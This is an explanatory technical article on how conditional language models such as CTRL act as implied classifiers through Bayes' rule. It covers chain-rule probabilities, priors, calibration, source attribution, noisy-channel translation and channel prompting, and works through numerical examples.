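# Conditional language models as implied attribute classifiers under Bayes' rule

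## What does it mean to say that a text generator is also a classifier?

A conditional language model is a program that writes text of a requested kind. Suppose a team collects online comments, labels each one "toxic" or "polite", and trains a model to write comments with the label placed in front. The model then produces an abusive or a polite comment depending on which label it is given.

The same model can also classify text, although nobody trained it to. Given an existing comment, such as "You people are hopeless", the model can compute how probable that exact wording is after each mark. If the wording is a hundred times more probable after "toxic" than after "polite", that is a reason to think the comment is toxic. Choosing the mark that makes the comment more probable is a way of classifying it using only the generator's probabilities.

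*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) uses Bayes' rule to turn a language model's probabilities into scores that rank the likely sources of a passage, and *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses such scores to steer a larger model away from toxic text. The fact that a model yields these scores does not establish how good they are or whether they reveal anything about the inside of the network.

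### How a language model gives a probability to a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Because the pieces can be as small as single letters, a model can spell out any word, even one absent from its training data. In next-token prediction, the model takes the tokens so far and outputs probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which sum to one. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

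Those one-step predictions also fix the probability of a whole text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give an example using a model that predicts each word from only the one before it. They estimated its probabilities by counting word pairs in 9,332 queries to a Berkeley restaurant information system. The probability is 0.25 that a sentence opens with "I", 0.33 that "want" follows "I", 0.0011 that "English" follows "want", 0.5 that "food" follows "English", and 0.68 that the sentence ends after "food". Multiplying these gives "I want English food" a probability of about 0.000031.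 "I want Chinese food" has a probability of about 0.00019, six times as high, mostly because users asked for Chinese food more often. Current models predict each word from far more of the preceding text, but a sentence's probability is still the product of its word probabilities.

A comment of 400 tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to store. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. Because the product shrinks as a text gets longer, a long courteous comment will nearly always be less probable than a short insult, so a text's probability means little on its own. To classify a text, we compare its probability under one label with its probability under the other. The difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities is the log-likelihood ratio.

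To judge how well a model predicts text in general, researchers use perplexity, which corrects for length. It is the inverse of the text's probability, with the *n*th root taken for a text of *n* tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_1,\dots,x_n)^{-1/n}$$

Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step, and lower is better. If a language has only three colour words and the model gives each a probability of one third, the perplexity is 3 on any sequence. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of about 1.89 on a sequence of four reds and a blue. On newspaper text, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that looks back one word and 109 for one that looks back two. They also warn that a lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance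 on a particular task, so a model's perplexity alone does not show how well it would classify.

### Training with a control code

The mark in front of each comment is a control code, a label placed before a text in training so that the model learns to write text of that kind. The code can stand for almost any attribute of a text, such as its topic, its star rating or the website it came from.

Training goes as it would without codes. The network receives the code and the tokens so far, outputs its probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Since the code sits at the very front, it is part of the context for every prediction that follows. With *c* for the code, the chain rule becomes

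$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},c)$$

Changing the code changes the probabilities much more at some places in the text than at others. When the code is "toxic", an insult may become many times more probable, while the probability of "the" barely changes. The evidence about the label is therefore spread over the whole text in differences that are mostly tiny. The network has no output that rates how toxic a text is, and this kind of training doesn't require it to predict the code from the text, because the code is always given as input.

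A comparison with an ordinary language model makes that last point clearer. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, consider a training corpus that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit. If the model gets no label, its prediction for the next token is a weighted average of two predictions, one suited to Wikipedia and one suited to Reddit:

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{text})=w_W\,p(\text{next}\mid\text{text, Wikipedia})+w_R\,p(\text{next}\mid\text{text, Reddit})$$

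Here "text" stands for the tokens so far. The weights $w_W$ and $w_R$ are the probabilities of each source given those tokens, and a few Reddit-like sentences are enough to shift them. If the model is given the source as an input, the weights drop out of the formula. A model without this label has to infer the source from the text to predict well, but having the label makes that inference unnecessary, at least on this idealised account.

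### Prior, posterior and two kinds of classifier

Turning two text probabilities into the probability of a label also requires a prior, which is the probability of the label before anyone has looked at the text. The result is the posterior, the probability of the label given the text. For the earlier comment that was a hundred times more probable after "toxic", the posterior probability that it is toxic is about 99% if half of all comments on the site are toxic. If only one comment in a hundred is toxic, the same model outputs give a posterior of about 50%.

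Bayes' rule combines the prior with a conditional language model's text probabilities to give a distribution p(code | text), here called the implied classifier.

Implied classifiers belong to an older family, generative classifiers, which model the text given the label and then invert that model with Bayes' rule. The standard example is naive Bayes, which ignores word order and treats words as independent of each other given the label. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, trace the use of Bayesian inference on texts back to Mosteller and Wallace in 1964 and give an example small enough to do by hand. The training data are five miniature film reviews, three negative and two positive, so the priors are 3/5 for negative and 2/5 for positive. The review to classify is "predictable with no fun". They drop the word "with" because it never occurs in the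 training data.

They then estimate how often each remaining word appears under each label, adding one to every count so that no word has a probability of zero. "Predictable" and "no" each get 2/34 under the negative label and 1/29 under the positive one, and "fun" gets 1/34 and 2/29. Multiplying each label's word probabilities together and by its prior gives about 0.000061 for negative and 0.000033 for positive, or roughly 65% to 35% once divided by their sum. Replacing the word counts with a neural network that accounts for word order and context gives an implied classifier in the sense used here, and the final arithmetic stays the same.

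A discriminative classifier instead learns p(label | text) directly. It learns whatever features of the text separate the labels and does not model the rest, so it can detect text with a given attribute, such as toxicity, but cannot generate it. Logistic regression is the classic example. A modern one is a neural network that turns the text into a list of numbers and passes them to a final layer with one output per label.

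The two kinds also differ in how much computation they need to classify a text. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds, trained from scratch on nine text-classification datasets. The generative model, which puts the label before the text, needs one run through the network for every candidate label, because each label gives the text a different probability. A discriminative classifier needs a single run however many labels there are. The paper also tests a "pseudo-generative" hybrid, which puts the label after the text and predicts it as the next token. This hybrid also needs only one run, but it is not an implied classifier because it predicts the label directly and never compares the text's probability under different labels.

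An implied classifier's probabilities add up to one over the candidate labels alone. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) makes this explicit for its own label-first model, which sums the log-probabilities of the text's tokens under each class and then rescales the results over the candidate classes. A model that has only the codes "toxic" and "polite" will therefore give a soup recipe some probability of being toxic. That probability assumes that one of the two labels is correct, so it can be high even when the text is very improbable under both.

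### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of texts for which a classifier's top label is correct. A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that labels given a probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting the probabilities of already trained classifiers, distinguishes two forms of calibration. Top-class calibration, the weaker form, requires this match only for the highest-scoring label, while full calibration requires it for all labels. The same classifier can be overconfident at some probabilities and underconfident at others. For example, it might be right only 50% of the time when it gives its top label a probability of 60%, but 99% of the time when it gives 90%.

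Accuracy and calibration do not guarantee each other. A classifier that labels 90 out of 100 comments correctly but assigns a probability of 99.9% to every answer is fairly accurate and badly calibrated. In a collection where exactly half the comments are toxic, a classifier that gives every comment a 50% chance of being toxic is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish toxic comments from the rest. The distinction matters when a probability triggers an action, for instance when a site hides comments above a 95% threshold and sends the doubtful ones to a human moderator.

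### Three claims that look like one

"This language model is also a toxicity classifier" can mean at least three things, and they need different kinds of support.

Saying that a text generator is also a classifier can mean that anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute a classifier from them. Given a prior over the codes and the probability of the text under each code, not all zero, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each code given the text. This is a mathematical result that no experiment could refute, but it is a very weak claim. Even an untrained network with random weights gives every comment some probability after "toxic" and some probability after "polite", so it also implies a classifier, though a worthless one.

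The sentence can also mean that the implied classifier is accurate and calibrated. This depends on how well the model's probabilities fit comments that people actually write, which Bayes' rule cannot establish. Testing it requires computing the posteriors for comments with known labels, counting the errors, and comparing the posteriors with the observed label frequencies. The results may differ across models, attributes and sets of texts.

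It can also mean that the network internally represents toxicity, which requires a state inside the network that carries information about toxicity and that later computation uses. The existence of an implied classifier doesn't establish this, even if the classifier is accurate. For example, comparing a new comment against two tables of word counts, one from toxic comments and one from polite ones, gives a working naive Bayes classifier, but neither table contains an entry for toxicity, and the comparison takes place outside them. A conditional language model is a single network and far more complicated, so it may well contain a state that tracks how toxic the text so far has been. The usual first test is a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the network uses it takes a further experiment,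 such as altering the state and measuring the change in the output.

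## How does Bayes' rule turn a conditional generator into a classifier?

A short proof shows that anyone with access to a conditional language model's probabilities can compute a classifier from them. It starts with a hypothetical procedure for producing labelled texts, in which we draw a code $c$ at random from the prior $p(c)$ and the model then writes a text $x$ with that code in front. The probability of producing a particular code and text is $p(c)\,p(x\mid c)$.

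The same probability can take another form. Start with the probability of getting the text $x$ at all, under whatever code, and multiply it by the share of those cases in which the code was $c$. That share is the posterior $p(c\mid x)$, so

$$p(x)\,p(c\mid x)=p(c)\,p(x\mid c)$$

Dividing both sides by $p(x)$ leaves the posterior alone on the left. There is no need to estimate $p(x)$ separately. Each text in this imaginary procedure comes from exactly one of the codes, so $p(x)$ is the sum of $p(c')\,p(x\mid c')$ over every code $c'$ on the list:

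$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{p(c)\,p(x\mid c)}{\sum_{c'}p(c')\,p(x\mid c')}$$

This is Bayes' rule. Everything on the right-hand side is either a prior or a text probability, which we can compute from the model's next-token predictions using the chain rule.

The denominator is the same for every code, so finding the most probable code only requires comparing the numerators. The formula fails if the text has probability zero under every code, because it then divides zero by zero. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) defines a generative classifier so that all classes tie in this case. Neural language models normally give every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so in practice the problem appears only when a program rounds a very small probability down to zero.

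### Adding up the evidence token by token

With two codes, $a$ and $b$, the rule is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one code divided by the probability of the other. Dividing the posterior of $a$ by the posterior of $b$ cancels the denominator. Taking logarithms and applying the chain rule then gives

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},a)}{p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},b)}$$

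The posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the text's log-likelihood ratio, which is a sum of one term per token. A token's term is positive if the token is more probable under $a$ and zero if it is equally probable under both codes. If the posterior log-odds $L$ are above zero, $a$ is the more probable code. With natural logarithms, the posterior probability of $a$ is $1/(1+e^{-L})$.

Naive Bayes has the same form. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) writes the naive Bayes decision as a sum of log ratios, one per feature, plus a term for the prior, and the sign of the total determines the class. In naive Bayes, a word contributes the same amount wherever it occurs, but in a conditional language model its contribution depends on all the text before it, so "good" can count towards "positive" after "a very" and towards "negative" after "not at all".

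### A worked example

Suppose a model can write film reviews under the codes "positive" and "negative", and someone wants to classify a review that opens with "A dull film". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability under "positive" | Probability under "negative" | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| dull | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
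| film | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| All three | 0.00004 | 0.00025 | 0.16 | −1.83 |

Nearly all the evidence comes from "dull", which is five times as probable under "negative". The word "film" contributes little because it follows "A dull" about equally often in each kind of review.

With equal priors, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 0.16, so the posterior for "positive" is 0.16/1.16, or about 0.14. If 90% of reviews are positive, the prior odds are 9 and the posterior odds are 9 × 0.16 = 1.44, so the posterior for "positive" is about 0.59. The most probable label therefore changes from "negative" to "positive" with the same model outputs. The change happens when the prior for "positive" is about 86%.

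Counting reviews gives the same answer, that a review opening with "A dull film" is probably positive. Out of a million reviews, 900,000 are positive, and a fraction 0.00004 of those, or 36, open with these words. Of the 100,000 negative reviews, a fraction 0.00025, or 25, do. So 36 of the 61 reviews with this opening, or 59%, are positive. In a longer review the prior would usually matter less, since it enters the sum once while every further token can add evidence.

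### What the calculation requires

Anyone who uses the formula has to fix the list of codes first, because the denominator sums over only those codes. Suppose the review model also had a code "mixed" that gave "A dull film" a probability of 0.00020. With equal priors on the three codes, the posterior for "positive" would fall from 14% to 8%, with 51% for "negative" and 41% for "mixed". The odds of "positive" to "negative" would stay at 0.16.

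The list of candidate labels can be very long. Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *What Language is This?*, use Bayes' rule to identify the language of a text, with 1,940 labels in their largest test. Their system, UniLID, has a separate table of token probabilities for each language. It finds the most probable way to split the text into tokens under each table, then chooses the language whose table gives the highest probability. Adding a language requires only a new table fitted to samples of that language, and the existing tables don't change. But when a conditional language model shares one network among all its codes, training it on a new code can also change its probabilities under the old ones.

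The codes must also be mutually exclusive, because their posteriors sum to one and a higher probability for one code lowers the total for the others. "Positive" and "negative" fit this requirement, but "toxic" and "about football" do not, since a comment can be both. Overlapping attributes can each have their own pair of codes, such as "toxic" against "not toxic" and "football" against "not football". Another option is one code for each combination of attributes, but ten yes-or-no attributes would need 1,024 codes.

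The prior normally has to come from outside the model, because training on texts with their codes given teaches the network how probable a text is under a code but not how common the code is. In GeDi, Krause and colleagues store the prior as one adjustable number per code, which they can learn from data, set by hand or leave at zero so that all codes are equally probable. Some training schemes do teach a model a prior. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains a large open language model with a line of metadata in front of each text, giving its content type, language, domain and source. Early in training the model has to predict this line as well as the text, so it also learns how often each kind of metadata occurs. Later it is trained to predict only the text. Any prior learned this way would reflect the mix of the training data, which may differ greatly from the mix of texts somebody later wants to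 classify.

Scoring the text once per code takes little compute for two codes but a lot for a thousand. UniLID avoids some of this work because the possible ways of splitting a text into tokens are the same for every language, so it lists them only once. It still has to find the best split separately for each language.

### Why exact probabilities would give the best possible classifier

If $p(x\mid c)$ were the true distribution of texts under each label and $p(c)$ the true share of each label, no method that uses only the text could classify more accurately than choosing the label with the highest posterior.

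To see why, take any rule $h$ that assigns one code, $h(x)$, to each text. When the text is $x$, the rule is right with probability $p(h(x)\mid x)$, so its overall accuracy is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,p(h(x)\mid x)$$

Each text $x$ contributes one term to this sum, and that term is at most $p(x)$ times the largest posterior for $x$. Choosing the most probable code for each text therefore maximizes the sum. Statisticians call this rule the Bayes classifier.

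Even this classifier makes mistakes when the same text can occur under both labels. On the site where 90% of reviews are positive, the best answer for a review that opens with "A dull film" is "positive", which is wrong for 25 of the 61 reviews that open that way. Only more information, such as the rest of the review, could reduce that error. The proof assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If deleting a polite comment is worse than missing a toxic one, a site could still use the exact posteriors, but it should delete a comment only when the probability that it is toxic is well above 50%.

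A real model only estimates these probabilities, and its errors carry over into the posterior. If the errors are similar under every code, they largely cancel, and the classifier can still choose the right label. For example, if a model gave "A dull film" half its true probability under both codes, the ratio would still be 0.16.

### CTRL's source attribution

Keskar and colleagues applied the rule to CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters that they trained on 140 GB of text. The text came from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's library of books, Amazon reviews, news sites, dozens of Reddit forums and other collections. They cut it into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put a code for the source at the front of each one. Since every sequence came from a single source, these codes divide the training data into sets that do not overlap, as Bayes' rule requires. For any text, they could then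 rank the sources by

$$p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$$

where the symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because a ranking does not need the denominator. They call this procedure source attribution.

Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same prior, so the sources are ranked by $p(x\mid c)$ alone. They found that using each source's share of the training data as the prior gave too much weight to the largest sources. In log-odds, a source with a thousand times as much text as another starts ahead by log 1,000, or about 6.9, whereas the words "A dull film" contributed only 1.83. A short text may therefore not contain enough evidence to overcome the difference in priors.

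The right prior depends on where the text comes from. For a passage drawn at random from CTRL's training data, each source's true share of the data would be the correct prior, and the theorem about the Bayes classifier would support using it. A sentence that a researcher types in as a test doesn't come from that mix, and no prior is obviously right for it. Equal priors give the posterior for an imaginary collection in which every source supplies the same number of texts. Keskar and colleagues illustrate the method with nine short texts and give no error rate for texts of known origin, so the examples don't show how often the rankings are correct.

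Many of the rankings are what one would expect. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent.", the top source is r/legaladvice (the "r/" marks a Reddit forum), followed by forums on personal finance and frugal living. The opening lines of Shakespeare's first sonnet go to Project Gutenberg. The results for two sentences about global warming are less intuitive:

| Text | Top three sources with a full stop | Top three sources without one |
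|---|---|---|
| Global warming is a lie | r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy, r/science | r/eli5, r/science, r/unpopularopinion |
| Global warming is a real phenomenon | OpenWebText, r/changemyview, r/science | r/eli5, r/science, r/changemyview |

OpenWebText is a collection of web pages, and r/eli5 ("Explain like I'm five") is a forum where people ask for simple explanations. r/eli5 ranks first for both sentences without the full stop and drops out of the top three with it. Salesforce's announcement of CTRL, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, explains that the version with a full stop is a complete statement, while the version without one may continue. If the full stop is its own token, it adds one more term to each comparison between sources in the log-odds formula. Plausibly, posts on r/eli5 seldom make a flat assertion and stop there, so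 the full stop counts heavily against that source.

The method gives different answers for the two strings. This is correct under Bayes' rule, because the strings are different evidence about where a text came from, but someone who wants to know which communities hold an opinion would expect the same answer for both.

A ranking also doesn't show how close the sources are. The program that Keskar and colleagues released prints the text's perplexity under each code instead of a posterior. With equal priors this gives the same order, since the text has the same number of tokens under every code and a lower perplexity means a higher probability. The likelihood ratio between two codes is the inverse ratio of their perplexities, raised to the power of the number of tokens. "I love God" has a perplexity of 55.7 under the code "Christianity" and 116.8 under "Atheism". If it is three tokens long,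 it is about nine times as probable under "Christianity". For a 24-word definition of anarchism, the figures are 34.45 under "Wikipedia" and 34.48 under "News". Assuming 30 tokens, "Wikipedia" ranks first even though the definition is only about 3% more probable under it than under "News".

### A code stands for part of the training data

Each of CTRL's codes refers to a particular collection of text, although the codes look like the names of attributes. "Horror" means the forum r/nosleep, "Legal" means r/legaladvice and "Reviews" means Amazon reviews. *BOLD* (2021), a benchmark for social bias in generated text, tests CTRL with three codes and traces them to English Wikipedia, r/changemyview and r/showerthoughts.

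A high posterior for "Horror" therefore means that a text resembles posts on r/nosleep more than it resembles the other sources. This is related to being frightening, but not the same. A terrifying chapter from a Victorian novel might well score higher under "Books", the code for Project Gutenberg. CTRL also has a code "Scary", for the forum r/scaryshortstories. The sentence "And then I saw him, the man in the mirror." has a perplexity of 17.9 under "Horror" and 18.6 under "Scary", so its probability of being a horror story is split between the two codes. Detecting horror in general would require adding the two posteriors.

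The same holds for a code like "toxic". If a team trains a model on comments that one website's moderators labelled toxic, the implied classifier detects text that resembles those comments. It would reflect the moderators' tendencies in judging comments, as well as the slang and favourite topics of the users who wrote them.

A pre-training experiment suggests that the wording of a code can matter very little. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained 1.6-billion-parameter models with each document's web domain placed in front of it for the first 90% of training. The resulting model averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, against 55.7 for a model trained without the domains. The average was again 56.7 when they replaced each domain with its own random string. They conclude that the domains help mainly by indicating which documents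 belong together. The tests measured general ability rather than source attribution, but the same reasoning applies to Bayes' rule. If Keskar and colleagues had replaced "Horror" with a random string, the string's posterior would still have measured resemblance to r/nosleep.

The wording of a code can matter when the code never appeared in training. Gao and colleagues invented a web address to suit each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and put it before the questions. The average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, a small gain measured on a single trained model. The text probabilities under an invented code depend on how the network generalises from familiar addresses, which makes the posterior for that code harder to interpret.

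The posterior compares a text's probability under different codes. It does not show which sources influenced the model as it generated the text, although Salesforce's announcement presented attribution as a way to identify them. Finding that out would take a different experiment, such as retraining the model without one of the forums and checking whether it still produces the text.

Keskar and colleagues state that attribution does not measure whether a text is true, and that contradictory statements often have the same sources because competing claims tend to appear in the same places. Without the full stop, r/eli5 and r/science are the top two sources for both sentences about global warming. "Atheism" ranks second for "I love God", presumably because people on that forum also write a lot about God.

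## How is this related to noisy-channel reasoning?

Engineers used the same calculation long before anyone built a conditional language model, under the name of the noisy channel. In Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, a sender transmits a message over a line that garbles part of it, and the receiver has to work out what the sender sent. The best guess depends on how probable each message was to begin with and how probably the line would turn it into what arrived. If $x$ is what arrived and $y$ is a possible message, the receiver picks

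$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\;p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

where "arg max" means the $y$ that makes the product largest. The product is the numerator of Bayes' rule.

Spelling correction is a simple case. Someone types "a letter form my mother". Suppose that people who mean "form" type it correctly 99% of the time, and that people who mean "from" type "form" by mistake 1% of the time. The typed word is then 99 times as likely if the person meant "form" as if they meant "from". But if "from" is 10,000 times as probable as "form" in that position, the odds are about 100 to 1 for "from", and the program should change the word.

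In speech recognition, the hidden message is a sentence and the garbled version is the sound of someone saying it. Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 treating a Russian article as English in a strange code, and in the early 1990s Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM built statistical translation on that idea. To translate French into English, their system treated the French sentence as a garbled English one and looked for the English sentence that best accounted for it.

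*The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) describes a practical advantage of working backwards like this. Only the channel, $p(x\mid y)$, has to be learned from translated pairs, which are scarce. The prior, $p(y)$, can be learned from any English text. The paper's Chinese–English system used 184,000 sentence pairs and 4.3 million English sentences without translations.

An implied classifier has the same parts:

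| | Translating French into English | Implied classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The French sentence | The text |
| Hidden source | An English sentence | A control code |
| Channel, $p(x\mid y)$ | A model that turns English into French | The conditional language model |
| Prior, $p(y)$ | A language model of English | The probability of each code |
| Candidates | Every possible English sentence | The codes on the list |

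The "noise" here is the variety of things people write. Someone who wants to write a negative review could produce any of millions of texts, and the channel gives the probability of each.

In translation, the language model supplies the prior, and a good one rules out most word sequences because they are not English, whereas in an implied classifier the language model is the channel and the prior is only a few numbers. The success of noisy-channel reasoning in translation is therefore weak evidence about classification. *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (Yee, Ng and colleagues, 2019) reranked 50 translations of each sentence proposed by a direct German–English system. Adding only a channel model to the direct score raised BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, from 34.5 to 35.1. Adding only a language model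 raised it to 36.0, and adding both raised it to 37.7. Much of the channel model's value therefore depended on a rich prior.

### The cost of search

When there are only two codes, a program can score the text under both and compare. A translator can't score every English sentence, so it has to build one word by word, which is slow with a channel model.

A direct model, which estimates $p(y\mid x)$, gives the probabilities of all possible next English words in one run. A channel model needs a separate run for each candidate word, because the word is part of what the model conditions on. Yu and colleagues note that the computation grows with the square of the vocabulary size. Their vocabularies had 20,000 English and 30,000 Chinese words, so extending a partial translation by one word would require computing up to 600 million word probabilities.

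They addressed this by generating 20 candidates at a time with a direct model, rescoring them with the channel model and keeping the best ten. Yee and colleagues did much the same with standard translation networks. They typically kept five partial translations and considered ten next words for each, which takes 50 channel evaluations per step, while the direct model needs five. *Language Models not just for Pre-training* (2020) reports that channel decoding is still much slower than direct decoding even with this kind of shortcut. Many later systems avoid the problem by generating several complete answers with a direct model and using the channel score only to choose among them.

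### Why channel scoring counts every word of the input

By the chain rule, the two log-scores are sums over different texts:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_j\log p(y_j\mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},x)$$

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\sum_i\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},y)$$

The direct score has one term for each word of the output. Each term is conditioned on the input $x$, but none measures whether the output covers it. The channel score has one term for each word of the input. If a translation leaves out "investigation", the Chinese word for it becomes hard to predict from the English, and its term lowers the total.

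Direct translation systems do leave things out. Once the first few words of a translation strongly predict the next one, the network can predict it well without using the input, a failure known as explaining away. *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) points out that the resulting translation can be fluent but fail to convey the original meaning. Yu and colleagues found examples in their own output. In one, their direct model summarised a report that the EU had offered Indonesia help "in coping with the spread of avian influenza" as an offer of cooperation "in avian flu", while the channel model kept "coping with".

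The channel system scored 26.28 BLEU on Chinese–English translation, compared with 23.33 for the comparable direct model, though a more conventional direct network reached 25.27. The channel system was less accurate than the direct one, at 78% against 88%, on a task where a model has to produce the inflected form of a German noun from its base form. This is probably because the base form is easy to recover even from a wrongly inflected noun. Channel scoring penalises outputs that make the input unlikely, but other mistakes have to be penalised by the prior.

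The same difference appears in classification. Suppose a 200-word film review contains the word "masterpiece". A direct classifier could base its whole answer on that word, while an implied classifier adds up 200 terms, one for each word. Some words, such as the name of an actor who mostly appears in popular films, favour one code for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's opinion, and channel scoring counts those words too.

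### Prompts in place of control codes

In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) applied noisy-channel reasoning to classification with OpenAI's GPT-2, a general-purpose language model trained without control codes. They used ordinary sentences in place of the codes. To classify the review "A three-hour cinema master class", they compared its probability after "It was great" with its probability after "It was terrible". They gave all labels the same prior.

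For the direct score, they put the review first and compared the probabilities of the two sentences after it. They also tested a corrected version of the direct score, which divides each label's probability after the review by its probability after an empty input:

$$\frac{p(\text{label}\mid\text{text})}{p(\text{label}\mid\text{empty input})}$$

The correction is needed because some labels are more common phrases than others. Suppose that after a review, "It was great" has a probability of 0.004 and "It was terrible" has a probability of 0.002, so "great" has the higher direct score. If the two sentences have probabilities of 0.006 and 0.001 after an empty input, the review has made "great" less probable and "terrible" twice as probable. Dividing each probability after the review by the one after an empty input gives corrected scores of 0.67 and 2, so the answer changes to "terrible".

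### Pointwise mutual information

Bayes' rule shows what this division has to do with the noisy channel. Writing $c$ for the label and $x$ for the text, and dividing $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)=p(c)\,p(x\mid c)$ by $p(x)\,p(c)$, gives

$$\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c)}=\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}$$

Bayes' rule gives $p(c\mid x)/p(c) = p(x\mid c)/p(x)$. The logarithm of either ratio is the pointwise mutual information of the text and the label, which measures how much more probable each becomes given the other. Since $p(x)$ is the same for every label, ranking labels by $p(c\mid x)/p(c)$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p(x\mid c)$. Direct scoring, if perfectly corrected for the label prior $p(c)$, would therefore choose the same label as channel scoring with equal priors.

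The scores that Min and colleagues used need not agree under Bayes' rule, for two reasons. First, GPT-2's probability for a label after a review and its probability for the review after a label come from two different strings, and its training doesn't force them to be consistent. Second, $p(c)$ is the label's average probability over all texts, and the label's probability after an empty input is only a substitute for that average.

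Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed the correction for multiple-choice questions, where the options can be any phrase. In one example, the model must choose what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model spreads its probability over every possible answer, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which is not among the options. "Puddle" can then beat "whirlpool bath" just because it is a more common word. Dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question corrects for how common the option is.

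Holtzman and colleagues found that a model's estimates of an answer's probability varied wildly without context, so they replaced the empty input with a short cue, such as "because" for questions about causes. On the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, they compared the corrected score with the usual one, which divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. Accuracy rose from 43.8% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA and from 57.4% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most natural continuation of a passage, it fell from 77.2% to 53.5%. The correction removes some of the evidence about how natural an ending sounds, which is useful in that task.

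It is hard to find a truly neutral input. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) averages the label probabilities after "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string. (It calls the correction calibration, but the aim is to remove a bias towards certain labels, which is not calibration in the usual sense.) *LAMPO* (2024) points out that "N/A" is in fact neutral and not hateful, so a model may be correct to give "neutral" or "non-hate" a high probability after it. Dividing by that probability then penalises the label because of a correct prediction. In tasks that compare two sentences, *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that using "N/A" for both biases a model towards predicting that one follows from the other, probably because they are identical.

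*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces the empty input with random words drawn from the texts to be classified and averages over several draws. This is closer to the definition of $p(c)$, since the words at least come from the right kind of text. The problem persists in models newer than GPT-2 and GPT-3, and *RBCorr* (2026), a method for removing bias towards certain answers, still uses division by the content-free probability as a baseline.

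### What Min and colleagues found

Their experiments cover eleven datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics and types of question, with two to 14 labels each. They worded the labels in four ways, because a small change of wording can alter the result a lot. In some experiments they also gave the model 16 labelled examples, either all in one prompt or one per prompt with the probabilities multiplied together. They drew the examples five times, which with the four wordings makes 20 runs per dataset. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the average run and then for the worst run, averaged over the datasets.

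| | Direct | Corrected direct | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 43.5 / 34.9 | 50.5 / 43.6 | 52.0 / 47.0 |
| 16 examples in one prompt | 38.5 / 29.1 | 48.8 / 36.9 | 58.9 / 50.8 |
| 16 examples, one per prompt | 41.4 / 31.4 | 55.8 / 43.6 | 57.3 / 49.8 |

The best channel method beat the best direct one by 3.1 points on average and by 7.2 points in the worst case. The worst case matters to anyone with too few labelled texts to tell a good wording from a bad one. Corrected direct scoring produced the most accurate run on most datasets, so the channel method did better on average because it was more consistent.

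Without examples, channel scoring beat plain direct scoring by 8.5 points, and correcting the direct score closed seven of those points. Most of the channel's apparent advantage in this setting therefore came from the direct score's bias towards certain labels, which one division could remove. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the direct score was right 63.0% of the time, the corrected score 80.3% and the channel score 77.1%. The channel kept a clear lead on datasets with many labels. For questions sorted into ten topics, the direct score was right 20.7% of the time, the corrected score 35.3% and the channel score 48.7%.

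Adding examples to the prompt made plain direct scoring worse, probably because it biased GPT-2 towards the labels that appeared in them. In channel scoring, the label is part of the input and the model never has to predict it, so this bias is less able to affect the scores.

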